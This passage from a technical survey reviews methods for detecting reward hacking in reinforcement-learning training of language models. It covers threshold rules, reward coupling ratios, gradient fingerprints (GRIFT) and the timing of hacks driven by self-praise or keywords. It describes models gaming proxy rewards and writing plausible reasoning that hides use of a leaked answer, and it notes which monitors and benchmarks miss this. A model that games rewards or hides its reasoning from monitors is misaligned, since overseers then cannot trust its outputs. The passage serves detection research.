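Fixed rules can automate part of this diagnosis. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained small agents in grid worlds on reward functions written by a language model. One rule flagged a possible hack when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded. Another flagged weak shaping when the average shaped reward was below 0.1 and fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded. The language model then revised the reward function.

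On one task, this raised success from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. But a control that gave the language model a general list of possible faults, without detecting which was present, achieved much of the improvement. The rules also raised false alarms on running and hopping tasks, which have no clear measure of success. They were not tested on language models in training, and their thresholds would need adjusting for each reward.

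### Comparing the proxy with other evidence

The diagnosis of run B depended on an independent measure. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) propose a test that takes less work: comparing the reward on training problems with the reward on held-out problems. They fit a curve to each reward and estimate how fast it approaches its plateau. The coupling ratio is the held-out rate divided by the training rate. A value near 1 means the two rewards improve together, and they interpret a value near zero as reward hacking.

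Three models were trained on grade-school mathematics with 4 or 16 answers per problem. With 4 answers, two of the models had ratios below 1 throughout training. A ratio below 1 is weak evidence of hacking, because ordinary overfitting would look the same. A hack that works on every problem would raise both rewards and keep the ratio near 1. The ratio is also undefined once the training reward stops rising, which is when a team most needs to explain why it stopped.

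Their other measurements are more useful for finding flat prompts. In runs with DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, a substantial share of groups eventually tied, although the overall gradient showed no instability. The model's entropy fell while its KL rose, which suggests that the policy was concentrating on fewer answers. Rising KL with stable entropy would indicate a broader shift in behaviour. Neither pattern shows whether the answers improved.

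Some bad answers come from the starting model, not from reinforcement learning. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these from failures due to training with the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of hacked answers among the prompts where the trained model earns a higher proxy reward than the starting model did. If this rate exceeds the overall share of hacked answers, the reward gains are concentrated on hacks.

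One study tested image-and-text models that had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. When a model with 2 billion weights was trained on it, this proxy reward rose, but a much larger judge model rated the answers worse than before, and 42.6% of them counted as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate was higher still. This supports the view that training caused failures, but the rate does not show whether the starting model had already failed on the same prompts. Counting the prompts that went from a good answer to a hacked one would be more direct.

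### Gradient fingerprints

Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal a hack, because the model can use a leaked answer and still write a plausible solution. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look instead at how the model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

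1. Select the five layers that change the model's internal representation of the text most, and add a small set of trainable weights to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to these added weights.
3. Compress the gradient into a shorter vector by random projection and scale it to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints of many answers into two clusters, and inspect the 16 most central answers in each to decide which cluster contains hacks.

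The tests covered mathematics and programming problems with a hint that gave away the solution, and multiple-choice logic questions that the model could guess. On the logic questions, GRIFT had an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines the share of hacks a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40%, and TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the answer, scored about 60%. On mathematics, GRIFT detected hacks reliably from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant around step 20.

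A fingerprint uses the gradient of the answer's probability, not of the expected reward. Answers that all score zero still have fingerprints, so the method does not detect a flat reward. It could help explain all-pass groups by separating correct solutions from hacks, but its accuracy fell once more than 90% of answers were hacks. It also always produces two clusters, even if a run contains no hacking, so whoever inspects them has to recognize when the split reflects something else.

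### When hacking begins

Reward hacking may begin only after a run has looked healthy for a few hundred steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this delay by adding known faults to a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise.

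Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps and compares the odds that a good answer has the feature with the odds that another answer has it.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Words of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
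| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Hacking tended to begin later when the feature was rarer in good answers than in bad ones, possibly because ordinary learning then works against the feature at first. This relationship is tentative because there were only six runs, but the starting times clearly varied. A team that stopped watching at step 300 would have missed half of the cases. The two runs without hacking might also have developed it with more training.

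The step at which reward hacking starts depends on how the start is defined. Wang and colleagues required both the gap between the proxy and rubric scores and the feature's share among top-scoring answers to pass a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and chose the most frequent result. For the format feature, the results ranged from step 301 to step 443. The gap is 0.5 times the share of answers with the feature, so this definition detects when the feature becomes common rather than when quality begins to fall.

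Comparing the final model with the starting model may not be enough to detect reward hacking. The medical model that learned to use particular words scored 44.4 on HealthBench, above the starting model's 42.8 but below the 47.4 of a model trained without the added fault. The first two scores alone would suggest that training had worked. A general benchmark could show no damage at all. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, slightly above the starting model's 10.3, even though its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 31.7 to 23.7.

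Wang and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that were given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best detector, an agent that compared answers from different stages of training and searched for the point where they changed, found all six hacks with an average error of 20 steps. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, and access to the score did not help. The comparison covers only runs with hacking, so it does not measure the false alarm rate.

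Rules that check for one known symptom can give a faster warning, as the entropy and prediction thresholds in the Dark Room study did, but they apply only to the hack they were designed for. An agent that searches for unexpected changes needs a record of what the policy wrote before the change, which can be made by saving answers to the same prompts at regular intervals from the start of training. Rescoring those answers later can show whether the reward still distinguished between them at each stage.
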